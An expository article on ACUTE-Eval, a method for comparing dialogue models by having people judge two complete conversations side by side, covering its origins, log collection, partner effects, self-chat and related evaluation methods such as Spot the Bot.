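# ACUTE-Eval: comparing dialogue models by having people read two whole conversations

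## Why researchers began comparing whole conversations in pairs

ACUTE-Eval measures which of two chatbots people prefer. A person reads two complete conversations side by side, one from each chatbot, and picks the better speaker. Li, Weston and Roller introduced it at Facebook AI Research in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) as an alternative to the two most common human evaluations at the time. They never spell out the acronym. Smith, Hsu and colleagues call the same procedure pairwise per-dialogue evaluation, or PW-Dialog, in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022).

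ACUTE-Eval compares dialogue models, programs that take the messages exchanged so far and produce the next one. Researchers first used it for open-ended chat, in which two speakers talk about their lives or a shared topic with no task to finish.

### Chat has no answer key

A researcher can score a restaurant-booking program by checking whether it booked the right table. Chat can't be scored this way, because almost any message has many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning an evening, one of whom has just suggested a movie. The recorded reply turns the idea down and asks for something more active, while a model's reply accepts happily and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, even though they have no words in common.

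That is a problem for the automatic scores that dialogue researchers had borrowed from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a model's output shares with a human-written reference, and penalises output that is too short. In translation, the source sentence determines most of the meaning, so good translations tend to overlap, but the reply about the Turing film would score zero.

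Liu and colleagues checked how far such scores track human opinion. They took 20 conversation openings from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each, and had 25 volunteers rate every reply from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU that looks at runs of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On the Ubuntu chats, no automatic score correlated significantly with them. The volunteers did agree with each other. When Liu and colleagues split them at random into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95. A hundred replies per corpus is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues say a larger one might help the versions of BLEU that count longer runs, but it would be unlikely to close a gap of that size.

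A competition two years later produced a more embarrassing case. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report on a contest among 23 teams' chatbots. One of its automatic scores was F1, which combines the fraction of the model's words that appear in the reference reply (precision) with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the model's reply (recall):

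F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The organisers found that a program that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6 on the test set. The best entrant, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5.

Hugging Face's model led on all three automatic scores but came second when crowdworkers (people paid per small task online) chatted with the finalists and rated them. It averaged 2.68 on a scale of 1 to 4, against 3.11 for a model called Lost in Conversation. In the conversations, the organisers noticed complaints that the Hugging Face model asked too many questions. It had opened a message with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, while humans did so 12 times. The organisers drew only a tentative conclusion from this. Each question might be a good message on its own, so only someone who reads the whole conversation would notice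 that there are too many.

### Choosing between two replies

Researchers doubted automatic scores, so they turned to human judges. The cheapest test shows a judge one message, or part of a conversation, followed by two possible replies, and asks which is better. Vinyals and Le (2015) used this test in *A Neural Conversational Model* to compare their model with CleverBot, an existing chatbot. Four people looked at both programs' answers to 200 questions, and an answer won if at least three of them preferred it. The new model won 97 questions and CleverBot won 60, with 20 ties and 23 disagreements.

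A test like this is quick to run, and it avoids the problem of some judges being stricter than others, since every judge has to pick a winner. Its weakness is that people usually wrote the conversation before the reply, if there is one. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, point out that a model tested this way never has to continue from its own earlier messages. The judge therefore can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer three times in a row.

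Dialogue models of the period often repeated themselves. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) found that a standard model reused a pair of adjacent words from one of its own previous messages 47% of the time, compared with 5% in human conversation. Suppressing this repetition raised the model's average enjoyment rating from 2.35 to 2.89 on a four-point scale, on which human partners scored 3.31. A test of single replies would have missed most of that improvement.

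Tests on single replies and tests on whole conversations can disagree sharply about the same pair of systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a model to keep a conversation going, rather than to produce the most likely next message, and compared it with the system they had started from. When judges compared single replies, the new model won 40% of comparisons and lost 36%. When they compared whole simulated conversations, five turns long, in which each system talked to a copy of itself, the new model won 72% and lost 12%. This pairwise comparison of whole conversations came three years before ACUTE-Eval, though the judges picked the better conversation rather than the better speaker.

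Google's work on its Meena chatbot provides a smaller example. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to compare Meena with Microsoft's DialoGPT and began with the version that had reportedly done best in single-reply tests. They switched to a larger version because the first seemed noticeably worse in preliminary multi-turn chats.

Researchers still compare single replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), two annotators choose between a model's completion of a conversation and the one a person wrote. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can write a fitting next line, but that is a narrower skill than being enjoyable to talk to for ten minutes.

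### Rating a whole chat

The other common test covers the full conversation. A person chats with one model for several turns and then gives it a Likert rating, a score on a short numbered scale. In ConvAI2, crowdworkers rated from 1 to 4 how much they had enjoyed talking to the other user.

Numerical ratings are hard to compare because people use rating scales differently, and one person's 2 may be another's 3. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2017) studied ratings from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon connected its customers to chatbots built by university teams. The ratings ran from one to five stars and had a standard deviation of 1.5, when the largest possible on that scale is 2. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between chatbots and between conversations, but the researchers also ran five user studies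 that tested the scale more directly. Each participant rated three chatbots, and participants often gave several the same score even though they had a clear order of preference among them.

Kulikov and colleagues tried to correct the ratings for rater bias. They treat the score that rater *j* gives model *i* as a draw from a normal distribution with mean *M<sub>i</sub>* + *B<sub>j</sub>*, where *M<sub>i</sub>* is the model's underlying quality and *B<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's generosity or harshness. They estimate both from all the scores using Bayesian inference. The correction helps with raters who are consistently generous or harsh. But it only shifts each rater's scores by a fixed amount, so it can't correct for someone who crowds every score into the middle of the scale. When the ConvAI2 organisers applied it, the ranking stayed the same.

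Likert ratings also suffer from anchoring, where the first system a rater sees sets the standard for the ones that follow. Li and colleagues describe this as a known problem but do not measure it. Smith and colleagues support the claim with psychology research, which finds that people are less reliable at rating things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart, and that earlier items affect how they judge later ones.

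If scores depend on who did the rating and what else they had seen, a 3.1 in one paper may not equal a 3.1 in another. See and colleagues faced this problem when they reported that their best model matched the ConvAI2 winner because both had a raw average of 3.1. They had to use raw averages because scores corrected for rater bias can't be compared across studies. Their conversations also lasted six turns, while ConvAI2's lasted four to six, and they had tidied the capitalisation of the chatbot's messages before showing them. A researcher who wants a sounder comparison has to collect and pay for new ratings of the old models along with the new one.

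### Putting two conversations side by side

See and colleagues also tried comparing conversations in pairs, in a short follow-up to their main study. They had built several models that favoured rarer, more specific words and expected people to find them more interesting, but the Likert ratings hardly changed. So they showed crowdworkers pairs of stored conversations, one from a more specific model and one from the baseline, and asked which speaker was more interesting to talk to. After they excluded careless workers, about 300 judgements remained for each pair of models.

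| Model | Average interestingness rating (1–4) | Share of paired votes won against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.96 | – |
| More specific, moderate setting | 3.00 | 75.5% |
| More specific, strong setting | 3.06 | 84.1% |
| More specific, learned in training | 2.90 | 56.2% |

All three margins were statistically significant, even for the model whose average rating had been slightly below the baseline's. But pairing may not fully explain the difference from the ratings. Raters were asked how interesting the *conversation* was, while the paired judges were asked about the *speaker*. See and colleagues suspect that their raters were scoring the chat task, which had limited interest, rather than the chatbot. The paired judges also read other people's conversations instead of having their own.

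Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, credit it as their starting point and developed a general method from it. To compare two models, researchers first collect logs, the stored text of complete conversations, usually of each model talking with people. They then show each judge a pair of logs, one per model, and ask a single question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The judge must choose one of the two speakers. Researchers add up the votes from many judges and use a binomial test to check whether the winner's share is larger than chance would readily produce. Because the logs are stored, researchers can compare a new model with models from older papers without collecting the older conversations again, although judges must vote on each new pairing.

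In an invented example, the judge sees two conversations side by side, with the human messages in gray. On the left, a person mentions getting back from a hiking trip in Norway. Speaker 1, in light blue, asks how the weather was. The person writes that it rained all week and their knees are ruined. Speaker 1 sympathises and asks whether they would go again with better boots. On the right, a different person says they teach seven-year-olds. Speaker 2, in dark blue, replies that this sounds like a lot of fun and asks what they do for a living. The person jokes that they still teach seven-year-olds, and Speaker 2 again replies that this sounds like a lot of fun.

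A judge would probably vote for Speaker 1 and might say that Speaker 2 doesn't listen. Neither of Speaker 2's messages is odd on its own. A judge who saw only the first half of Speaker 2's first message, as a reply to the news about teaching, could well have preferred it to a question about the weather.

Each log has two speakers, but the judge assesses only the evaluated speaker, who is normally the model, and not the partner. Partners differ from log to log, and a model that happened to get a witty one could otherwise get credit for the wit. The teacher in this example may be the funniest of the four speakers, but that should not affect the judgment. This is why the partner's text is gray and why judges are instructed to do their best to disregard the quality of the gray speakers, an instruction See and colleagues had already used.

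A judge who disregards the partner's quality still needs to read the partner's words to tell whether the evaluated speaker's replies make sense. Those words are often evidence about the model too. Dinan and colleagues quote a ConvAI2 conversation in which a model asked what the person did for a living after the person had already explained, and the person replied, "I just told you silly". They also found that better-rated models tended to draw longer messages from people, although people may partly have been copying the length of the model's messages. A partner's boredom or irritation can therefore be a fair sign of how the model is doing, but whether the partner is charming is mostly luck, and judges have to use their own judgment to separate the two.

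### The two chat tasks of the original study

Li and colleagues tried the method on two existing kinds of conversation. The first, PersonaChat, imitates strangers getting acquainted. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write 1,155 personas, each a few short sentences such as "I like to ski" or "I recently got a cat". They paired up other crowdworkers, gave each a persona to play, and told them to chat naturally and try to get to know each other. Early on, the workers talked about their own characters too much, so the team added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. They collected 10,907 conversations, with each speaker taking at least six to eight turns. ConvAI2 used the same task. In an evaluation, a model plays one character and a person plays the other.

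The conversations are friendly and shallow. Dinan and colleagues concede that a model can do well in them without long-term memory or much knowledge of the topics it mentions.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) requires more depth and gives the two speakers different roles. The apprentice is a curious learner, and the wizard is a knowledgeable partner. Before each of the wizard's messages, a search system shows only the wizard passages from Wikipedia that may be relevant. The wizard can base a reply on a sentence from them, but is told to work the text into an engaging reply rather than parrot it. Crowdworkers produced 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

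When researchers test a model on this task, the model plays the wizard and a person plays the apprentice. Unlike in PersonaChat, the two speakers have different roles, so it makes sense to ask judges which speaker is more knowledgeable as well as which is more engaging. Judges do not necessarily check the facts, so their votes on the knowledge question measure how knowledgeable a speaker seemed.

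## Collecting conversations between people and models

The first stage of ACUTE-Eval is to collect conversations between people and each model. Researchers must decide who will chat with the model, what to tell them, how the chat should open and how long it should last. Roller, Dinan and colleagues warn in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that these choices can strongly affect how well a model does. The paper introduced BlenderBot, a family of Facebook chatbots, and used ACUTE-Eval as its main test.

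### Who chats, and under what instructions

Li and colleagues mostly reused existing conversations. They compared seven PersonaChat models and took logs for three from the ConvAI2 competition and for another three from See and colleagues' study. They collected new conversations only for the seventh, the Polyencoder, which picks its replies from a large stock of existing messages, because its developers had not published any logs. They also had existing logs for all four Wizard of Wikipedia models. The reused logs contained 100 conversations per model.

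The ConvAI2 logs came from paid crowdworkers. The organisers also tried volunteers, who chatted with the finalist models through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. This was closer to how people would use a chatbot, but many of the volunteers' chats were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions. One person typed little except "Bye" and "Yo" and then gave the model five out of five. Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to pick out the good chats, so they discarded the volunteers' results. Smith and colleagues still see a case for unpaid users, since people who want to talk to a chatbot may do so more naturally.

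Roller and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no persona or topic. The person wrote "Hi!" and then chatted with the model about anything for at least 14 turns, or seven messages each. The researchers gave the model a random two-sentence persona and, a third of the time, a topic. They collected 100 conversations per model. They put no safety filter on the models, but they ran a toxicity classifier over the people's messages and dropped the conversations it flagged.

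| Logs | Who chatted with the model | Persona or topic | Opening | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Crowdworkers | A persona for each side | Free | 4–6 turns each |
| Meena | Crowdworkers, by Google's account | None for the person | "Hi!" | 14–28 turns in total |
| BlenderBot | Crowdworkers | A persona and sometimes a topic for the model | "Hi!" | At least 14 turns in total |
| Smith and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Two persona sentences for the person | "Hi!" | 6 turns each |

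A fixed greeting gives every model the same start, but it also steers the chat towards small talk. What people know about their partner also affects the conversation. The crowdworkers in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot, and Google's researchers note that people in this position occasionally say unusual things to test its limits. A judge who later reads such a log sees an odder conversation than two people would have had.

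### Reusing stored logs

Each model needs only one set of conversation logs, which can be reused in every comparison. Li and colleagues had eight sets for PersonaChat, seven from models and one from people talking to each other, enough for 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. A ninth set would have added eight more pairs. With a per-turn choice, where the person chatting picks between two models' replies after every message, each pair would have needed its own chats.

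Urbanek, Dinan and colleagues list chatting with a model and comparing two finished conversations as separate tasks in ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for dialogue research. Smith and colleagues point to example settings for running the comparison on existing logs.

Reusing published conversations helps most when nobody else can run the model. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, explained that Google was holding back a public demo of Meena because of safety and bias, and was still weighing whether to release the model. But Google published conversations with Meena, so Roller and colleagues could collect their own chats with BlenderBot and show judges the two sets side by side. The best version of BlenderBot won 75% of votes on which speaker the judge would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, and 65% on which speaker sounded more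 human.

Google had removed some toxic conversations before publishing the logs. Roller and colleagues used every log they could get and acknowledged that the gap might affect their results. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose Google removed a fraction *f* of the logs, and Meena would have won every vote on them. Meena's win rate on the first question would then have been

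0.25 × (1 − *f*) + *f*

and this reaches one half only if *f* is at least a third. On the second question, *f* would have to be about 23%. Toxic conversations would more likely have cost Meena votes than won them, so the removal probably flattered Meena and BlenderBot's lead looks safe. Closer results are less secure. A version of BlenderBot with no minimum reply length tied with Meena at 50% on the first question, and a few missing logs could have tipped that matchup either way.

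The full version of Meena also used a classifier to remove potentially toxic replies before anyone saw them. Judges were therefore comparing Meena plus a filter with BlenderBot alone, which probably gave Meena another advantage.

It is harder to tell which model the other differences favoured. Roller and colleagues tried to copy Google's setup, but the two teams describe it differently. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, crowdworkers chatted with Meena, while company volunteers talked to each other and, through public web apps, to two other chatbots, Mitsuku and XiaoIce. According to Roller and colleagues, Google employees held the Meena chats and knew which model they were talking to, since the logs contain greetings like "Hi Meena!". The teams also disagree about who said "Hi!" first, though this hardly matters. An employee who knows the project might be more patient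 with the chatbot than a crowdworker, or more eager to expose its mistakes.

The conversations may also have differed in length. Adiwardana and Luong report 1,600 to 2,400 turns from about 100 conversations with each chatbot, or 16 to 24 per conversation. Roller and colleagues describe theirs as 14 turns long.

The 2019 study had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its judges compared ConvAI2 logs with logs from See and colleagues, although the two sets differed in length and capitalisation. Showing both logs to one judge does not correct for differences in the conditions under which the chats took place.

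Reusing conversations also limits researchers to models that someone already chose to test with people. In ConvAI2, only the seven teams with the best automatic scores qualified for human evaluation. Lost in Conversation, which people liked best, had ranked sixth of 23 on those scores. If a better model ranked eighth, there are no crowdworker logs of it to reuse.

### How partners respond to the model

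Some models will get wittier partners than others, but over 100 logs this should roughly even out, provided the partners come from the same pool and follow the same instructions. If one model talked to employees and another to crowdworkers, more logs won't remove the difference, and the comparison then depends heavily on judges following the instruction to ignore the quality of the gray speaker.

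This is difficult because people adapt to the model they are talking to. Roller and colleagues measured average message length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Evaluated speaker | Tokens per message | Partner's tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Meena | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| BlenderBot, no minimum reply length | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| BlenderBot, minimum of 20 tokens | 21.3 | 16.3 |
| Person | 18.0 | 18.0 |

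People wrote about twice as much to the best BlenderBot as they did to Meena. Roller and colleagues think this is partly a sign of interest, since people are more willing to make the effort of typing when they are engaged. But people also match the length of what they read. The cleanest comparison is between the two BlenderBot rows, because they share an underlying model and one team collected both sets of logs. Making the model write longer messages raised the average length of its partners' messages from 11.3 tokens to 16.3.

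Matching can't explain everything, though, because Meena's partners wrote less than those of the BlenderBot with no minimum, even though Meena's own messages were slightly longer. They may have been less interested. They may also have been busy, since Google asked them to label each of Meena's replies as sensible or not, and as specific or not, while they chatted.

In ConvAI2, people wrote almost exactly as many words per message to the finalist they enjoyed least as to the winner. The ADAPT Centre's model had the lowest rating of the six finalists, at 1.6 out of 4, yet people's messages to it averaged 11.8 words. Its own messages were the longest, averaging 15.1 words, compared with 10.2 for the winner's. Dinan and colleagues suspect that people were mimicking the model.

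The gray text is therefore partly evidence about the model, but judges have to separate that evidence from the partner's personality. Li and colleagues do not measure how well judges do this. In their checks with the same model on both sides, the votes split close to 50–50, but both sides presumably had the same kind of partner. A more direct test would be to collect one model's conversations with employees and with crowdworkers, then check whether judges comparing the two sets still split evenly.

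### Faults that short chats rarely bring out

BlenderBot's best version came close to matching people in ACUTE-Eval votes. Roller and colleagues did not believe it was anywhere near as good at conversation as this result would suggest, and they described the faults that their evaluation had not exposed.

The first is factual error. The researchers found it fairly easy to goad the model into making things up. When they asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described an Italian football player. Crowdworkers rarely ran into this because their chats began with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics. The chats were usually too short to go deeper, and the model often changed the subject first.

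This also makes it hard to show that a remedy works. Roller and colleagues built a version of BlenderBot that could look things up in Wikipedia. It won 61% of votes against Meena on the long-conversation question, compared with 75% for the same-sized version without Wikipedia. They suggest that the chats rarely called for deeper knowledge, and that the model sometimes used its knowledge wrongly or when it wasn't needed. The second is a real fault that should lose votes, but a chat about pets and hobbies gives the model few chances to gain votes by using its knowledge well.

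Forgetting is another fault that they saw relatively rarely. For example, a person mentions having a dog, and later the model asks what pets they have. Sometimes the model still has the earlier message but fails to use it. In other cases the message is gone, because BlenderBot could take in only the last 128 tokens of a conversation, which is between three and four exchanges at the average message lengths above. By the end of a 14-turn chat, the model would typically have lost the first half. This did surprisingly little damage, most likely because people making small talk with a stranger seldom return to what they said at the start.

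Stock phrases are almost impossible to notice in a single log. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. It used "lot of fun" 39 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, and the humans used neither. Someone who talked to BlenderBot every day would soon tire of this, but a judge sees one of its conversations at a time, where a question about hobbies is normal.

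Roller and colleagues trained another version to avoid overused phrases. Its uses of "Do you have" fell from 110 to 60, but its win rate against Meena on the long-conversation question also fell, from 75% to 64%. Its win rate on sounding human rose from 65% to 70%. The training may have changed other things about the model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the phrases. They do show that a model can repeat itself much less across conversations without winning more votes for engagement.

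Dinan and colleagues had noticed something similar in ConvAI2. Lost in Conversation won even though only 86% of its messages were unique across its logs, compared with 97% for Hugging Face's model and 99% for humans. The researchers thought the repetition could bother users of a deployed chatbot but had probably not affected such short evaluations.

BlenderBot also tended to agree with everyone. If a person mentioned having a dog, it would reply that it had one too and loved walking it. This can be charming within one conversation, and judges are unlikely to penalise it unless they see the model give a different account of its life in the next conversation.

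### Longer conversations

One remedy is to let people chat for longer. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* says that even 14 to 28 turns may be too few to cover deeper topics or test long-term memory, and may give too much weight to greetings and goodbyes. Google's logs also contain some evidence that faults build up over a conversation. In about a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena, the model began repeating itself towards the end. It told one person five times that it would love to go to Japan. Google's researchers then added a rule that blocked most of these repeats.

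In a preliminary experiment with BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues tested whether the model got worse as a conversation went on. They collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and compared the second halves with their usual 14-turn conversations from the same model. They found no statistically significant difference.

They suggest that either 28 turns is still too short or judges need to see the whole conversation at once. The second explanation seems particularly plausible, because cutting the log in half hides the faults that a longer chat should reveal. If a person mentions their dog in turn 5 and the model asks if they have any pets in turn 20, a judge who starts reading at turn 15 will find the question reasonable.

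Roller and colleagues doubted that judges could read much longer logs in full. Judges take no part in the conversations, so they have to read two whole logs for each vote. This looks manageable at 28 turns, since two logs of that length come to about 1,050 tokens, or less than a thousand words, at BlenderBot's average message lengths. But Roller and colleagues expected their chatbots to become dull over days or weeks of conversation, and it would be unreasonable to ask a crowdworker to read two logs that long for one vote. They suggest keeping the chats short and giving people a topic to discuss in depth, as in Wizard of Wikipedia. That would expose more factual errors but do little to reveal stock phrases.

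Some recent evaluations don't use live human partners. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) start from a single request to an AI assistant and generate related user messages to go before it. They stop at eight user messages in all, to avoid testing how well models handle very long texts. A strong model writes the assistant's earlier replies, and the model under test writes only the last one. A language model then compares this reply with one written to the same request without the earlier conversation. Graf and colleagues chose this comparison to separate how well a model handles a conversation from how well it handles the request itself. They note that large collections of multi-turn conversations are hard to build, because human chats are expensive and simulating users is difficult.

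Every model therefore gets the same partner and the same history, which removes the differences between pools of partners that make reused logs hard to compare. But the history no longer includes the model's own earlier messages, so the test can't show whether the model repeats itself or bores its partner. Older tests of single replies miss some of the same problems.

Graf and colleagues control for length better than Roller and colleagues did. Roller and colleagues compared second halves with different conversations on different topics, while Graf and colleagues compare a model's reply late in a conversation with its reply to the same request made on its own. For nine of the ten models they tested, the reply in the conversation lost more often than it won. GPT-5 Chat's won only 40% of the time. This suggests that even a fairly short conversation can weaken a model's replies, and that researchers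 may need closely matched comparisons to detect the effect. It does not show that BlenderBot was getting worse after turn 14, because the models Graf and colleagues tested answer requests rather than make small talk.

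## Conversations a model holds with itself

Collecting conversations between people and models is slow. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had three experts from their lab talk to PersonaChat models, and the average conversation took almost four minutes. At that rate, 100 conversations take more than six hours per model, and a developer testing ten versions has to collect a new set for each. Self-chat avoids this delay by having the model write both sides of the conversation.

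The researcher gives the model an opening, and the model writes a message as the first speaker. The software then gives the same model the conversation so far, and the model replies as the second speaker. The two roles alternate until the conversation reaches a set length. Judges then compare the self-chats of two models just as they would compare logs of conversations between people and models.

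Some models always give the same reply to the same text, so self-chats that start alike would stay identical. Roller and colleagues started each self-chat from different material: a persona for each side, a pair of opening messages, and sometimes a topic. In one example from the dataset they used, one speaker designs video games, the other wears cat-eye glasses, and the opening messages are about which games they like.

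Self-chat also changes the role of the gray text, because the model writes the partner's turns too. How witty the partner is depends on the model, whereas in a human-model log it is mostly luck. A dull model therefore gets a dull partner, which gives the evaluated speaker less to respond to.

### The 2019 test

Li and colleagues ran all 28 PersonaChat matchups twice, once with human-model logs and once with self-chats. Human-human logs served as the baseline. Both times, judges chose who they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation.

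Apart from the Hugging Face model, the systems finished in the same order. Humans came first, followed by the Polyencoder, Lost in Conversation, See and colleagues' Interesting and Inquisitive models, the ConvAI2 organisers' simple baseline, and See and colleagues' Repetition-controlled model.

The exact match was partly luck, because some adjacent models were almost tied. Lost in Conversation beat the Interesting model by only 52% to 48% with human partners and 51% to 49% in self-chat. The win rates are better evidence of agreement. Across the 21 matchups without the Hugging Face model, they differed between the two conditions by about five percentage points on average. The higher-ranked system also tended to win by slightly more in self-chat, averaging 63% of votes compared with 59% with human partners, possibly because weak models had weak partners in self-chat.

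The Hugging Face model's results were very different:

| Opponent | Hugging Face win rate, human-model logs | Hugging Face win rate, self-chats |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition-controlled | 54% | 42% |
| ConvAI2 baseline | 55% | 26% |
| Inquisitive | 51% | 25% |
| Interesting | 45% | 16% |
| Lost in Conversation | 46% | 19% |
| Polyencoder | 43% | 18% |
| Humans | 36% | 19% |

(Li and colleagues give the Interesting model 81% in its self-chat matchup, which does not add up to 100 with the 16% here, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

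The Hugging Face model was in the middle of the field when it talked with people, but it lost to every other system in self-chat. Li and colleagues found that its conversations with itself, unlike the other models', quickly degenerated and did not look natural, but they don't explain why. A researcher who relied on self-chat alone would have ranked this model last, although ConvAI2's crowdworkers ranked it second.

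Anyone who reads a few of the logs will notice this kind of failure, but the logs don't show whether people talking to the model would ever run into it. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments and advise care in drawing conclusions from it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were copying conversations from their training data. A powerful model could do this, and judges would then be voting on human writing. Because the Polyencoder always picks existing messages, they looked for copied exchanges, meaning a message together with its reply, rather than single copied messages. Fewer than 1% of the Polyencoder's exchanges came straight from the training data. Inquisitive had the highest rate, roughly 10%, because it opened nearly every conversation with the same "how are you" greeting and answer. A check for exact copies would presumably miss reworded ones.

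### Choosing between versions of BlenderBot

Roller and colleagues used self-chat to narrow down their designs and kept human-model chats for the final evaluation. They collected about 140 votes per matchup. One of their first choices was between three types of model. A retrieval model, such as the Polyencoder, picks its reply from existing messages, while a generative model generates a new one. A hybrid, which they call retrieve-and-refine, is given the reply a retrieval model would have picked and then generates its own.

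| Matchup | Self-chats | Human-model chats, after the settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval against generative | 67–33 | 29–71 |
| Retrieval against hybrid | 60–40 | 30–70 |
| Hybrid against generative | 60–40 | 56–44 |

The generative model lost to the retrieval model in self-chat but beat it with human partners. This reversal can't show that self-chat was misleading, because the models changed between the two tests along with the partner. Roller and colleagues had begun requiring the generative and hybrid models to write at least 20 tokens per reply. They think this setting caused the reversal, and they had been pointed to it by other self-chat matchups, which it won easily.

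They also ran a test that comes closer to separating the two changes. They removed the minimum length from the hybrid and generative models and collected new human-model chats. The hybrid beat the generative model by a statistically significant margin, as the self-chats would have predicted. They don't report the same test for retrieval against generative, so it's unclear whether the 67–33 result would have held with human partners.

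Three other self-chat findings did hold up in the comparisons with Meena. Setting a minimum length helped, and so did further training on conversations that show personality, knowledge and empathy. Without that training, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's win rate on the long-conversation question fell from 75% to 53%. Size also helped, as a 90-million-parameter version won only 61% of the time.

The version trained to avoid overused phrases beat the standard version 54–46 in self-chat, but the standard version won more votes against Meena. The self-chat margin was small enough to be chance, as were several others that the developers used to choose settings such as how many candidate replies the model considers at once. This is a reasonable way to make small choices, because picking the worse of two nearly equal settings does little harm.

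### A partner that never objects

A more basic objection to self-chat is that no person questions or corrects the model. Its partner has the same training and gaps in knowledge, so it is unlikely to notice a false claim. The partner also doesn't get bored, change the subject to something difficult, or complain that it has already answered a question. Judges can still spot a repetition or contradiction in the log, but not a fault that only appears when someone probes for it, like BlenderBot's invented football player.

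Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, checked a self-chat result against people's reactions. Their chatbot tries to persuade its partner to donate to charity. Before each message, one version drafts two candidates, simulates two three-message continuations of each, and sends the candidate whose continuations score better on average. The team had earlier compared this planning version with a basic one in self-chat, using software rather than judges to score the conversations. The planning version's conversations had more positive sentiment and showed more intent to donate.

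In the new study, 30 students each chatted with one of the two versions. Those who got the planning version found it friendlier and more confident, which fits the self-chat result. But they were less willing to use it again, and their reported desire to donate did not increase significantly.

Sanders and colleagues suspect that the planning version was too pushy. They cite a 2017 negotiation study by Lewis and colleagues, in which people walked away more often from agents built to pursue their goals harder. When those agents negotiated with a basic agent, they reached more agreements than two basic agents did, so a model is apparently less likely than a person to walk away from hard bargaining.

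However, the charity study is weak evidence for this. The students did not report feeling significantly more pressured by the planning version. After excluding one outlier from each group, the researchers had 28 students. They tested 19 questions, so they should expect about one significant difference by chance. The planning version also took 5 to 10 seconds to reply, which alone could put people off using it again. Logs don't record waiting time, so people reading them would miss this problem in ACUTE-Eval even if the model had talked with human partners.

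Other evidence is more encouraging. Sanders and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in which automatic scores for six chatbots' self-chats had a correlation above 0.7 with ratings from people who had talked to the same chatbots.

Newer models can still behave oddly when they talk to themselves. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had current models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with copies of themselves and with other models. Each model's self-chats tended to end in a style particular to that model. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation it was having.

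They then measured how much a different partner changed where a model's conversations ended up. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and scored the models on a scale where 0 means that a model finished where it does in self-chat and 1 means that it finished where its partner does in self-chat. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27, so self-chat is a worse guide to how GPT-4.1 nano behaves with others than to how Claude Haiku does. All the partners were models, so the study doesn't show how far a person would move either of them.

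Ko and Geiping also describe an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two drifted from philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols. A judge reading a long self-chat would have to vote on this behavior, even though someone asking the model for a recipe would never see it. In the experiments for *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two different models became repetitive, possibly in part because the researchers cut every message off at 50 tokens. Self-chats still carry a risk of collapse, though the Hugging Face model's collapse was extreme for its time.

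### Pairing different chatbots

Deriu and colleagues replace self-chat with conversations between two different chatbots. In their method, Spot the Bot, a judge reads the start of a conversation and labels each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The researchers mix in conversations between people so that judges can't assume every speaker is a bot. A speaker labelled human beats one labelled unsure or bot, and unsure beats bot. The win rate of chatbot *A* against chatbot *B* is

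wins of *A* over *B* / (wins of *A* over *B* + wins of *B* over *A*)

so ties don't count.

For PersonaChat, some judges read the first two exchanges of each conversation, while others read the first three or five. The researchers then use survival analysis, a technique from medical research, to estimate how likely each chatbot is to remain undetected after a given number of exchanges. If a judge reads five exchanges without labelling a chatbot as a bot, it has survived for at least five. If the judge does label it as a bot, they recognised it at some point in those five, but the researchers can't tell when. Judges also say which speaker was more fluent, sensible and specific. Chatbots that made sense generally survived longer, while being specific mostly made little difference.

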